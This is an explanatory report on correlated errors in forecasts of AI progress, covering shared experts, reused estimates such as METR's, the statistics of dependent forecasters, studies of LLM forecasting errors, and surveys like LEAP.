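# Correlated Error in AI Forecasting Models: Shared Experts, Reused Estimates and Dependent Parameters

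## What are correlated errors, and why do they matter for forecasts about AI?

Correlated errors are mistakes that tend to go in the same direction at the same time, so averaging does not cancel them. The idea comes from statistics and matters wherever people pool judgments in the hope that the pool will be more accurate than most of its members. Forecasts about artificial intelligence depend heavily on such pooling. To predict when AI will reach some level of ability, a forecaster needs numbers that nobody can observe, and estimates them from expert opinion, the impressions of staff at AI companies and a few widely cited studies. Where these sources overlap, a single mistake can enter many forecasts, which then agree and seem to confirm one another.

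Suppose ten people forecast the year of some event. A common misconception makes all their forecasts three years too late, and each forecast also has a personal error, typically four years too early or too late. Averaging the forecasts largely cancels the personal errors. Their contribution to the average's error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, to about 1.3 years for ten forecasters and 0.4 years for a hundred. The shared three-year error remains however many people take part. Most real groups lie somewhere between full independence and full overlap, and statisticians have a formula for how many independent experts would be as informative as such a group.

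Economic forecasting offers one example of this among real people. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) covers more than ten thousand forecasting contests from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters. The crowd's pooled forecast missed by around 20 percent on average, compared with 31 percent for a standard statistical method and 15 percent for the winner of each contest, whom nobody can identify beforehand. Pooling helped, but the data contradicted the usual explanation for why it does, which is that individual judgments scatter symmetrically around the true value. Averaging does not remove a bias that the forecasters share.

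### Timelines models, takeoff models and their inputs

A timelines model forecasts when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A takeoff model forecasts how fast AI will improve once it does much of AI research. Both consist of equations, whose numerical inputs, such as the yearly rate of software progress, are called parameters. Three quantities appear often in these models.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI can work alone.

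Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 2x means engineers work twice as fast as they would without AI, and 1x means AI makes no difference.

Effective compute is training compute (the amount of calculation used to build an AI) multiplied by the efficiency gains from better software. A company that doubles the efficiency of its software without changing its hardware doubles its effective compute.

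A small model shows how such parameters produce a date. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a version with only three parameters: coding uplift today, the time that uplift minus one takes to double, and the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists. (The model subtracts one because an uplift of 1x is no gain.) Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were 2x, five months and 20x. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

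Nobody can look up any of the three numbers. Measuring today's uplift would require watching the same engineers do the same work without AI, at companies where everybody now uses it. The evidence that Kokotajlo weighed ranged from a METR study with results between 1.04x and 1.2x to a staff survey at Anthropic with an average of 4x. METR thought its own results were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the other two parameters stay the same, a starting uplift of 4x brings the date forward to about 13 months away, while 1.2x pushes it back to about 33 months. The doubling time is even harder to estimate, because it requires two good measurements of uplift and there is not yet one. The forecasters also could not measure the uplift of an Automated Coder, because none existed when they made their estimate.

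Time horizon looks firmer because METR measures it, but the measurement relies on human task times that are themselves estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in the same reanalysis. Such an error is correlated because every AI's horizon depends on the same human times, so all the horizons shift together. It largely cancels out when comparing an AI with its predecessor, but remains in full when estimating how long a task an AI can do.

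Equal steps in time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that the tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The supply of tasks also runs out at long horizons, and in May 2026 METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. Forecasters who use time horizons must also guess which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, and Lifland and his co-authors doubt that any finite horizon does.

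Because each parameter is a guess, modellers give it a range instead of a single value and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each parameter from its range, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle date is the median, and removing the earliest and latest tenth of the dates leaves the range to which the model assigns 80 percent probability. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 such runs of the takeoff model by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Forecasters often adjust the result by hand afterwards. Brendan Halstead's simulations gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60 percent.

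The simulation carries the uncertainty in the inputs through to the output, but it cannot correct a range that is too high or too low. If the people who supplied the ranges share a misconception, even ten thousand runs will not remove the resulting error.

### Agreeing, and being wrong together

People who look up a train in the same accurate timetable will all give the same correct departure time, so their answers are correlated without any error. If the timetable is out of date, they will all give the same wrong time, which is correlated error. The answers alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

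The same ambiguity arises when forecasters revise their estimates together. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, and that Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Both may have read the new evidence correctly, or it may have misled them both.

Measuring correlated errors requires knowing the true answers, usually to many questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three AI models from different companies 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had already resolved. For each question, he subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the model's probability to get a signed error, then measured how closely the models' errors rose and fell together. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means the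 errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people in a crowd. Because the models' errors were so similar, asking a second model added little to asking one. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" on average.

Part of that 0.77 would arise even without shared sources. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it a low probability, so their errors point the same way. A war or an unexpected breakthrough would likewise make most AI forecasts wrong together, however independent the forecasters were. Careful sourcing can still prevent the additional error that comes from copying.

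Long-range AI forecasts can't yet be scored like the 568 resolved questions, because an Automated Coder will arrive only once, if it does, and until then there is no outcome to compare with the forecasts. Some shorter-range predictions can already be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI progress on the quantities they could measure had run at roughly 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, underestimated progress instead. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Seven weeks later, when a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. So forecasters who know one another's work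 well do not always err in the same direction, at least over a year or so.

In a more worrying case, the AI Futures Project used a METR estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had each run the group's model with their own parameters, and even the most aggressive of the three forecasts gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the estimate is right, all three forecasters were surprised in the same direction. But the estimate has a wide margin of error, and one surprise is little evidence from which to calculate a correlation.

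The remaining evidence is indirect. We can check who supplied each number, whom they had consulted, and which study it was based on. Overlap among these sources is a reason to expect correlated errors, but it doesn't measure how correlated they are, because two forecasters may start from the same figure and adjust it differently.

### Four routes to shared error

Forecasts can share errors because forecasters consult each other and sometimes defer, adopting another person's estimate instead of forming their own. For example, Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction, pointed to a doubling time for coding uplift of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought the true figure was longer. This may well have improved his estimate, but it also means that his figure and Lifland's provide less evidence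 than two independent estimates would. If Lifland is wrong, some of his error is now in both.

*The same interests.* People who have never met can make the same error if they have similar reasons to favour a particular view. An AI company's employees who say how much AI speeds up their work are judging their own employer's product, and Lifland and his co-authors think that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the effect. Asking more employees would make the average steadier but no more accurate. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report that Anthropic published in February, gave the company's staff survey little weight for other reasons, including its sample size and framing, and earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

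Forecasts can share an error when they rely on the same published estimate. On November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI itself. The next day, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used that estimate to argue that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Four days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all moved to the view that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, and named the METR report as their biggest single source. The two forecasts were therefore largely one warning rather than two independent ones. Outsiders can do little to check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent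 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate may still be right, but any error in it entered both forecasts within a week.

A single forecaster can mishandle correlated error within one model by sampling related parameters separately. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for how quickly AI systems acquire research taste, the skill of choosing good research directions and experiments, and another for how far a top human researcher's taste exceeds a median researcher's. In August 2026 Lifland raised the first from 2.1 to 2.3 and the second from 3.7 to 4 because of a single forthcoming evaluation by the group P-Zero Research. If that evaluation is mistaken, both numbers are probably too high. A simulation that drew them independently would often pair a high value of one with a low value of the other, and would rarely produce runs in which both are high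 or both are low. When two parameters push the result in the same direction, those rare runs give the earliest and latest dates.

Agreement between forecasters looks like stronger evidence than it is when they rely on the same people, share interests or reuse the same numbers. Sampling related parameters separately distorts a model's output range. In a case like Lifland's, the range would be too narrow, making the forecast date seem more certain than is justified.

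## How much does each extra expert add when experts share information?

How much an extra expert adds depends on how many experts there already are and how correlated their errors are. Every extra expert helps when the errors are unrelated, but when they are strongly correlated, a fourth expert adds little and a hundredth adds almost nothing.

### Counting experts

Suppose n experts each estimate the same unknown number, such as the year in which an Automated Coder will arrive. Each expert's error has a mean of zero and a variance (average squared error) of s². The errors of any two experts have correlation ρ (rho).

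The error of the group's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum has two ingredients: each expert's own variance, which makes ns² in all, and a term ρs² for every ordered pair of different experts, of which there are n(n − 1). Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so:

variance of the average = (ns² + n(n − 1)ρs²) / n² = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As the group grows, the term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks but the ρ before it stays the same, so the variance never falls below ρs².

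The correlation ρ is the fraction of the forecasters' average squared error that comes from their shared error. In the earlier example, ten forecasters had a shared error of three years and personal errors of four. If nobody knows beforehand whether the shared misconception makes the forecasts too early or too late, each forecaster's squared error averages 9 + 16 = 25, a typical miss of five years, and ρ is 9/25, or 0.36. Averaging the ten forecasts divides the 16 by ten but leaves the 9 unchanged, so the group typically misses by about 3.3 years.

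The effective number of experts is the number of fully independent experts who would do as well as the group. An average of m independent experts has variance s²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives:

effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As more experts are added, the equivalent number of independent experts approaches a limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the experts' errors. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts count as 2.7 independent ones and a hundred count as 3.3. If each expert typically misses by ten years, the average of ten misses by about 6.1 years, compared with 3.2 if their errors were independent. Adding ninety more experts would reduce the 6.1 years only to 5.5. At this correlation, the second expert adds about as much as half an independent expert, and the eleventh about a twentieth.

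| Error correlation | 2 experts | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Even a small correlation between experts' errors greatly reduces the information a large group provides. At a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in real data, a hundred experts provide about as much information as fifty independent ones.

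The variance formula is textbook statistics, but its use for counting experts goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). Clemen and Winkler modelled sources whose errors follow a joint distribution, usually a multidimensional bell curve, and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They also found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. A follow-up note, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), calls their result surprising in its subtitle and offers an intuition for it.

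### Experts of unequal quality

The formula assumes that all experts are equally accurate. Suppose instead that expert A typically misses by five years and expert B by ten. If their errors are independent, the best weighted average gives B a weight of 20 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for B is zero, so adding B doesn't improve the forecast even though B knows the subject.

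Above a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for B becomes negative. At 0.8 it is minus one third, with four thirds on A. B's error is then largely a bigger version of A's, so the gap between the two forecasts indicates the direction of the error. Moving from A's forecast away from B's cuts the typical error from 5 years to about 4.5. This requires knowing the correlation, however. If the errors are independent, the same weights raise the typical error to about 7.5 years, so a forecaster who is unsure of the correlation does better to ignore B than to give B a negative weight.

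### How correlated are real experts?

The correlation range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human crowds comes from a 2014 study by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. Correlations in that range would cap the effective size of any crowd at about three to ten people. The correlation could well be higher for long-range AI forecasts, which nobody can score yet.

Statisticians have no agreed way to handle correlated experts. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) list them among the field's major challenges in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, a review of research on combining expert forecasts, and note that sophisticated weighting schemes have improved only marginally on the plain average.

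People often fail to discount agreement among experts who have shared information. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil) describes earlier experiments in which several informants each drew a ball from an urn in private and guessed which colour was more common in it. In one version the informants announced their guesses in turn, so the later ones heard the earlier guesses. In another they told only the participant. Participants trusted a unanimous verdict equally in both versions. They became suspicious when one of three informants dissented, or when all three had looked at the same ball.

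The participants were right that influence between experts is not always harmful. If the first speakers know more than the rest, deferring to them can make a consensus more reliable. But the reason to believe the consensus is then the first speakers' knowledge, and the number of people who repeat it adds little.

### Shared evidence without shared mistakes

Experts can share information without sharing errors, which changes the best way to combine their forecasts. Suppose the number of months an event slips past its expected date is the sum of three independent pieces of evidence, X1, X2 and X3. Two experts both know X1 from a published study, but only expert A knows X2 and only expert B knows X3. Each treats the piece they don't know as zero, so A forecasts X1 + X2 and B forecasts X1 + X3.

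Suppose experts A and B have both read a study that points to a delay of nine months. A also has private evidence for four more months, and B has private evidence for two more. The true delay is 15 months, the sum of all three, but A forecasts 13 and B forecasts 11 because neither has the other's private evidence.

- Averaging the two forecasts gives 12. The study gets its full weight, but each private piece gets only half, because one expert knows it and the other one's forecast dilutes it.
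- Adding the two forecasts gives 24, because the study enters twice.
- Adding them and subtracting the study's nine months gives 15, the right answer.

The correct method requires knowing how much of each forecast comes from the study. Someone who sees only the forecasts 13 and 11 can't tell, because they could come from experts who share everything except a small disagreement or from experts with nothing in common.

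Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, showed that in this set-up the average weights shared information correctly and performs poorly only because it gives private evidence too little weight. Statisticians had sometimes blamed the poor performance on counting shared information too often. If the combiner must fix the weights beforehand, the best ones add up to more than 1. When the three pieces of evidence are equally variable, each forecast should get a weight of two thirds, which gives 16 months in the example. These weights wrongly count the study one and a third times, but the extra weight on the private evidence more than makes up for that error.

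Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the general formula for these weights, which uses the variance of each forecast and the covariance of each pair. For n experts who are all alike, the weights sum to n/(1 + (n − 1)c), where c is the correlation between their forecasts. The effective number of experts has the same formula, but with a different correlation in place of c. The best method is to add the forecasts if the experts share no evidence (c = 0) and to average them if they share all of it (c = 1).

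The swap matters because, in this example, the shared study makes the forecasts similar but leaves their errors uncorrelated. A's error comes from not knowing X3 and B's from not knowing X2, and X2 and X3 are independent.

All this supposes that the study is sound. Suppose it contains a mistake, unknown to both experts and as variable as each piece of evidence. Both forecasts now contain the mistake, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Here is the average squared error of each method, in units where every piece of evidence has variance 1:

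| Method | Study sound | Study flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Average the forecasts | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Add the forecasts | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Weight each by two thirds | 0.33 | 2.11 |
| Add, then subtract the study once | 0 | 1.00 |

The two-thirds weights beat the average only when the study is sound. If the study is flawed, they do worse because they count its error one and a third times. The case for going beyond a plain average is therefore strongest when experts have separate, trustworthy evidence, and weakest when they all rely on one figure that might be wrong.

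The same is true of probabilities. In an example of Neyman's, two experts estimate the chance that a coin lands heads, starting from the assumption that every possible bias is equally likely. Each sees one flip come up heads and raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips, even though their reports are the same in both cases. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes a spectrum between these extremes, on which the best method moves smoothly away from averaging as the overlap falls.

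Real crowds differ in how much evidence their members share. At a country fair in Plymouth in 1906, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was one pound off the true weight of 1,198 pounds. Satopää attributes this to everyone looking at the same ox, which left hardly any private evidence for the average to neglect. In the Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of forecasts about world events, the average forecasts were too timid. Pushing them away from 50 percent made them more accurate, which suggests that the forecasters held different evidence. Neyman reports that doubling the log-odds of the average works well on real data. Because independent evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, such a crowd has, loosely speaking, about two experts' worth of separate evidence, however many people are in it.

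### Why the forecasts alone are not enough

Without some assumption about how the experts' information fits together, no method of combining forecasts can guarantee a better result than answering 50 percent every time. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) shows this with two experts who each see one of two signals, where the event happens only for certain pairings. Each signal is useless alone, so both experts say 50 percent, even though their signals together determine the outcome.

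That case is contrived, but the ordinary kind of overlap is nearly as bad in large groups. In an extended version of the study example, each of n experts knows the study and one private piece of evidence, all equally variable. Neyman's formula gives the best possible weights for someone who sees only the forecasts, even if that person knows what kind of evidence each expert has. The weighted forecast accounts for 89 percent of the variance of the true answer with two experts, 33 percent with ten, and 4 percent with a hundred. The hundred experts together know everything, but their forecasts count the study a hundred times, which obscures the private evidence.

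Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* that one more question solves this problem. The combiner also asks A to predict B's forecast. A knows nothing about B's private evidence, so A's best guess is the forecast the study implies, which is nine months in the example. The combiner can then subtract this shared part from each forecast and recover each expert's private evidence exactly. The method needs experts who know what their colleagues have read and who answer the extra question as carefully as the main one.

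### Three language models and 568 questions

How much weight Spiro's average error correlation of 0.77 can bear depends on the details of his study.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 568 questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, and each had at least 20 human forecasters. GPT-4o and Claude had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.82, while the other two pairs had correlations of about 0.75. Spiro put the questions to the models in 2025, so some answers may have been in their training data. To address this, he excluded 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. The correlation on the remaining questions was 0.78.

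Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as 1.18 independent forecasters. Spiro gives about 1.3, but that is the upper limit as the number of such models grows.

Neither number separates shared misconceptions from shared bad luck, and luck alone can produce a very high correlation. Suppose every question were a fair coin toss, and two forecasters each answered 50 percent, give or take an independent random variation of 10 points. They would share no misconceptions, but their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 because the outcome of the toss dominates both. Averaging the two forecasts would barely help, as the formula implies, but only because there was so little avoidable error to remove.

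The human crowd on Metaculus provides a rough check on how much luck contributed to the models' errors. The crowd's average squared error on the same questions was 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. The crowd faced the same luck as the models, so luck accounts for at most about half of the models' squared error. Much of the remainder must be common to the three models, or the correlation would be far lower. Some of it may come from a lack of news, because the crowd could follow events while a question was open and the models had only a title and a background description.

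Spiro then looked for signs that the models' mistakes had spread to people. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after January 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20. But it had also moved towards the truth, as crowds do when events unfold, and the models' predictions lay partly in that direction. After he allowed for this, the crowd had moved only 2.3 percent of the way towards the models, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

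This null result is weak evidence that forecasters were ignoring AI. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Spiro estimates that he would have needed around 500 questions. The data are compatible with anything from a slight movement away from the models to a 7 percent movement towards them. The crowd forecast is also a median, so a few people copying from a chatbot would hardly shift it. A bigger problem is that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not exist in early 2023. The test used them as stand-ins for the first version of ChatGPT, which forecasters had been able to consult for about two months. It can't show what happens among people who use much better models every day.

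In his third study, Spiro compared the biases of people and models across five topics. Before ChatGPT launched, both overestimated the same kinds of events, with a correlation of 0.87 between their patterns of bias. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by an average of 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models inherited these biases from human writing. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28, whereas it should have stayed positive if people were copying the models. But each correlation uses only five data points, one per topic, and the technology figures come from 16 questions before the launch and eight after it. In a statistical test, the change in correlation could easily have been due to chance. If Spiro is right that models inherited human biases, an AI is a poor source of a second opinion for people as well as for other AIs.

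### Newer models

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasting errors with those of GPT-5 and its smaller version. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about statistics and world events with 7,383 human forecasts. It was 0.22 when people and AI predicted the size of the effects in 43 social science experiments.

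The ForecastBench correlation is suspiciously high. The human forecasts there had an average squared error of 0.51, twice what answering 50 percent to every question would give, and the AI's 0.45 was little better. Errors that large come from confident wrong answers, so an oddity in the question set may explain part of the correlation. The result for the experiments looks more ordinary. A cautious method of combining the human and AI forecasts reduced the squared error by about 3 percent compared with using the human forecasts alone. The gain was small despite the low correlation, partly because the AI's squared error was nearly three times as large as the people's.

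Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors less similar to people's by changing its instructions. Asking it to reason against the obvious view cut the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the experiments, the only negative result among the 12 combinations of instructions and tasks. Telling it to correct for human errors raised the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.995. These figures all compare AI with people, so they don't show whether the newest models from different companies still make the same mistakes as one another.

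## Do forecasters of AI progress rely on the same people?

Some do, at least in the online communities where people argue most about AI timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of two such forums said whose forecasts they relied on. Apart from themselves, they named one forecaster at least twice as often as anyone else. Surveys of researchers, economists and policy staff cover much broader groups, whose members disagree a great deal. But recent AI progress has surprised most of those members in the same direction.

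### The 2022 deference survey

*Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports the answers of 91 people who use LessWrong or the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about risks from AI. Anyone could take part. Respondents ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines.

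The two most common answers by far were Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, and "inside view", meaning that respondents relied on their own judgment. After these came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each with at least about twice as many mentions as anyone further down the list. The organisers also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

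Counting names overstates how varied the answers were. The organisers thought that some of these people's views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, so they also grouped the answers into clusters. One cluster, named after Open Philanthropy, contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and "Bioanchors", a report by Cotra. A respondent who chose Cotra first and Bioanchors second had therefore used two of three choices on one person's work. The clusters were the organisers' judgment, and they noted that other groupings were possible.

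They also warned that their respondents were probably not typical even of the two forums. The survey recorded the order of people's choices but not the weight they gave each one, and respondents may have differed on what counted as deferring rather than thinking for themselves. Readers argued in the comments that having your own view is prestigious in these communities, so some people may have claimed one, even anonymously, or may not have noticed how much of it came from others. One reader suggested that the survey really showed whom people claim to defer to. Respondents who named less prominent forecasters may also have been relying indirectly on Cotra or Kokotajlo, because those forecasters may have deferred to one of the two.

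Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. It describes one community a month before ChatGPT launched, and years before METR's time horizons gave forecasters a new common reference point.

### How one estimate becomes many

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the forum post that advertised the survey, suggested that few people who state a timeline have worked it out themselves. If so, readers may be treating one another's dates as independent evidence when they all come from the same ten or so people.

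One commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted expected it. He asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was right, and AI reached the milestone about a year later. But if the other chains also led back to him, the dozen forecasts gave no more evidence than his alone, and they would all have been wrong if he had been.

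Deferring to others is often sensible for the individual, which makes the problem hard to avoid. Suppose a well-known forecaster and ten readers each make an independent estimate that typically misses by ten years. The average of all eleven typically misses by 3.0 years. Now suppose each reader moves halfway towards the well-known forecaster. Each reader's typical miss falls to 7.1 years, because each now combines two independent estimates. But the average's typical miss rises to 5.6 years, because the well-known forecaster's estimate now has more than half of the weight. The errors of any two readers also have a correlation of 0.5, so by the formula for the effective number of experts, any number of such readers counts as at most two independent ones.

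Deferring to others helps each reader but hurts anyone who averages the readers' estimates. Readers can avoid this loss by publishing the estimate they held before deferring. One forecaster says in a comment on the forum post *Broad Timelines* that they usually give probabilities close to that earlier view to prevent "deference cascades". But they find it hard to separate their views from before and after deferring, because even the earlier view came out of conversations with many other people.

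Conversations can also pass on errors when nobody defers. On the EA Forum, deferring means giving weight to another person's belief without engaging with the argument for it. Someone who hears the argument, finds it convincing and adopts it has formed an independent impression. This distinction is useful for judging how carefully a person has thought, but it matters less for correlated errors, because if the argument has a flaw, everyone who is convinced by it makes the same mistake.

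Another commenter doubted that people can tell whether they are forming their own view or deferring to someone else's. A listener who hears a technical reason for expecting AI soon may believe that the reason convinced them, when they were mostly persuaded by the speaker's reputation. The listener has also heard only the arguments that the speaker chose to pass on. Some of the "inside view" answers in the 2022 survey were probably formed this way, but we can't tell how many from the survey.

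### Whom the larger surveys ask

One remedy is to ask people outside the usual group of forecasters. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (April 2025) compared forecasts from two people on the project, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, with a pooled forecast from three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. All of them forecast when there would be a superhuman coder, an AI that is better than the best engineers at a leading AI company. Using one of the project's models with their own inputs, Lifland arrived at 2028, Jurkovic at 2027 and the FutureSearch group at 2032. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* reports that their medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033 after they allowed for factors outside the models.

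The outside forecasters gave later dates in both cases, although they were working within someone else's model. FutureSearch later noted that AI 2027's authors had moved towards its date. By January 2026 Lifland's median was early 2032, but he and Kokotajlo moved their dates earlier again in the following months. Three outside forecasters are too few to show whether other professionals would have agreed.

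For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the California research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. Few of them are likely to belong to the circle that the forum survey described. They are experts in AI but not in forecasting, and small differences in wording changed their answers a lot. The pooled forecast from the survey, which ran in autumn 2023, gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the 50% date was 2116.

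The Forecasting Research Institute recruits from several professions for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first 339 experts, who were computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. The team found candidates through citation counts, conference papers, staff lists and *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. It also let invitees recommend others, which added 172 names. Sixty "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

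Of the experts who accepted the invitation, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 percent of all invitees. The team defined ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Eight percent of respondents worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18 percent of invitees. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to match the invitees, the results barely changed, so the surplus of people with ties to effective altruism did little to distort the panel's forecasts. But reweighting can't remove an influence shared by every kind of expert, because it only changes how much each kind counts.

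The institute also ran a study of economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants needed a doctorate in economics or a related field and a job as an economist in academia, government or industry. The entry rules gave an economist at a leading AI company as an example of someone who qualified. A group labeled "economists" may therefore include employees of the companies whose progress it is forecasting.

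The table lists the groups' most recent median dates and the original AI 2027 forecasts. The economists' study did not include a question about dates.

| Forecasters | Time of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Jurkovic for AI 2027 | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 and 2028 |
| Three forecasters at FutureSearch | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's research staff | 2027 |
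| AI researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers in the same survey | Autumn 2023 | Machines better in every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 |

The LEAP dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They are for an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates are also conditional on such an AI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Without that condition, the expert date moves to between 2050 and 2065.

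Strictly speaking, the question was when more than half of LEAP's own panellists would agree that such an AI exists, so each expert had to forecast the others' opinions. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that similar wording caused confusion in the panel's first wave. The LEAP team had reported a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of panellists would describe progress as rapid. The team has since corrected its text.

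### Does the choice of group decide the forecast?

Experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts in LEAP. Murphy and colleagues compared the four professions in pairs on every question with a clear direction and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The groups were small, so the test could have missed modest differences, but the results do not support the popular idea that economists are sceptics and AI company staff are optimists. Individuals differed much more. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51 percent of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's uncertainty about their own answer accounted for the rest.

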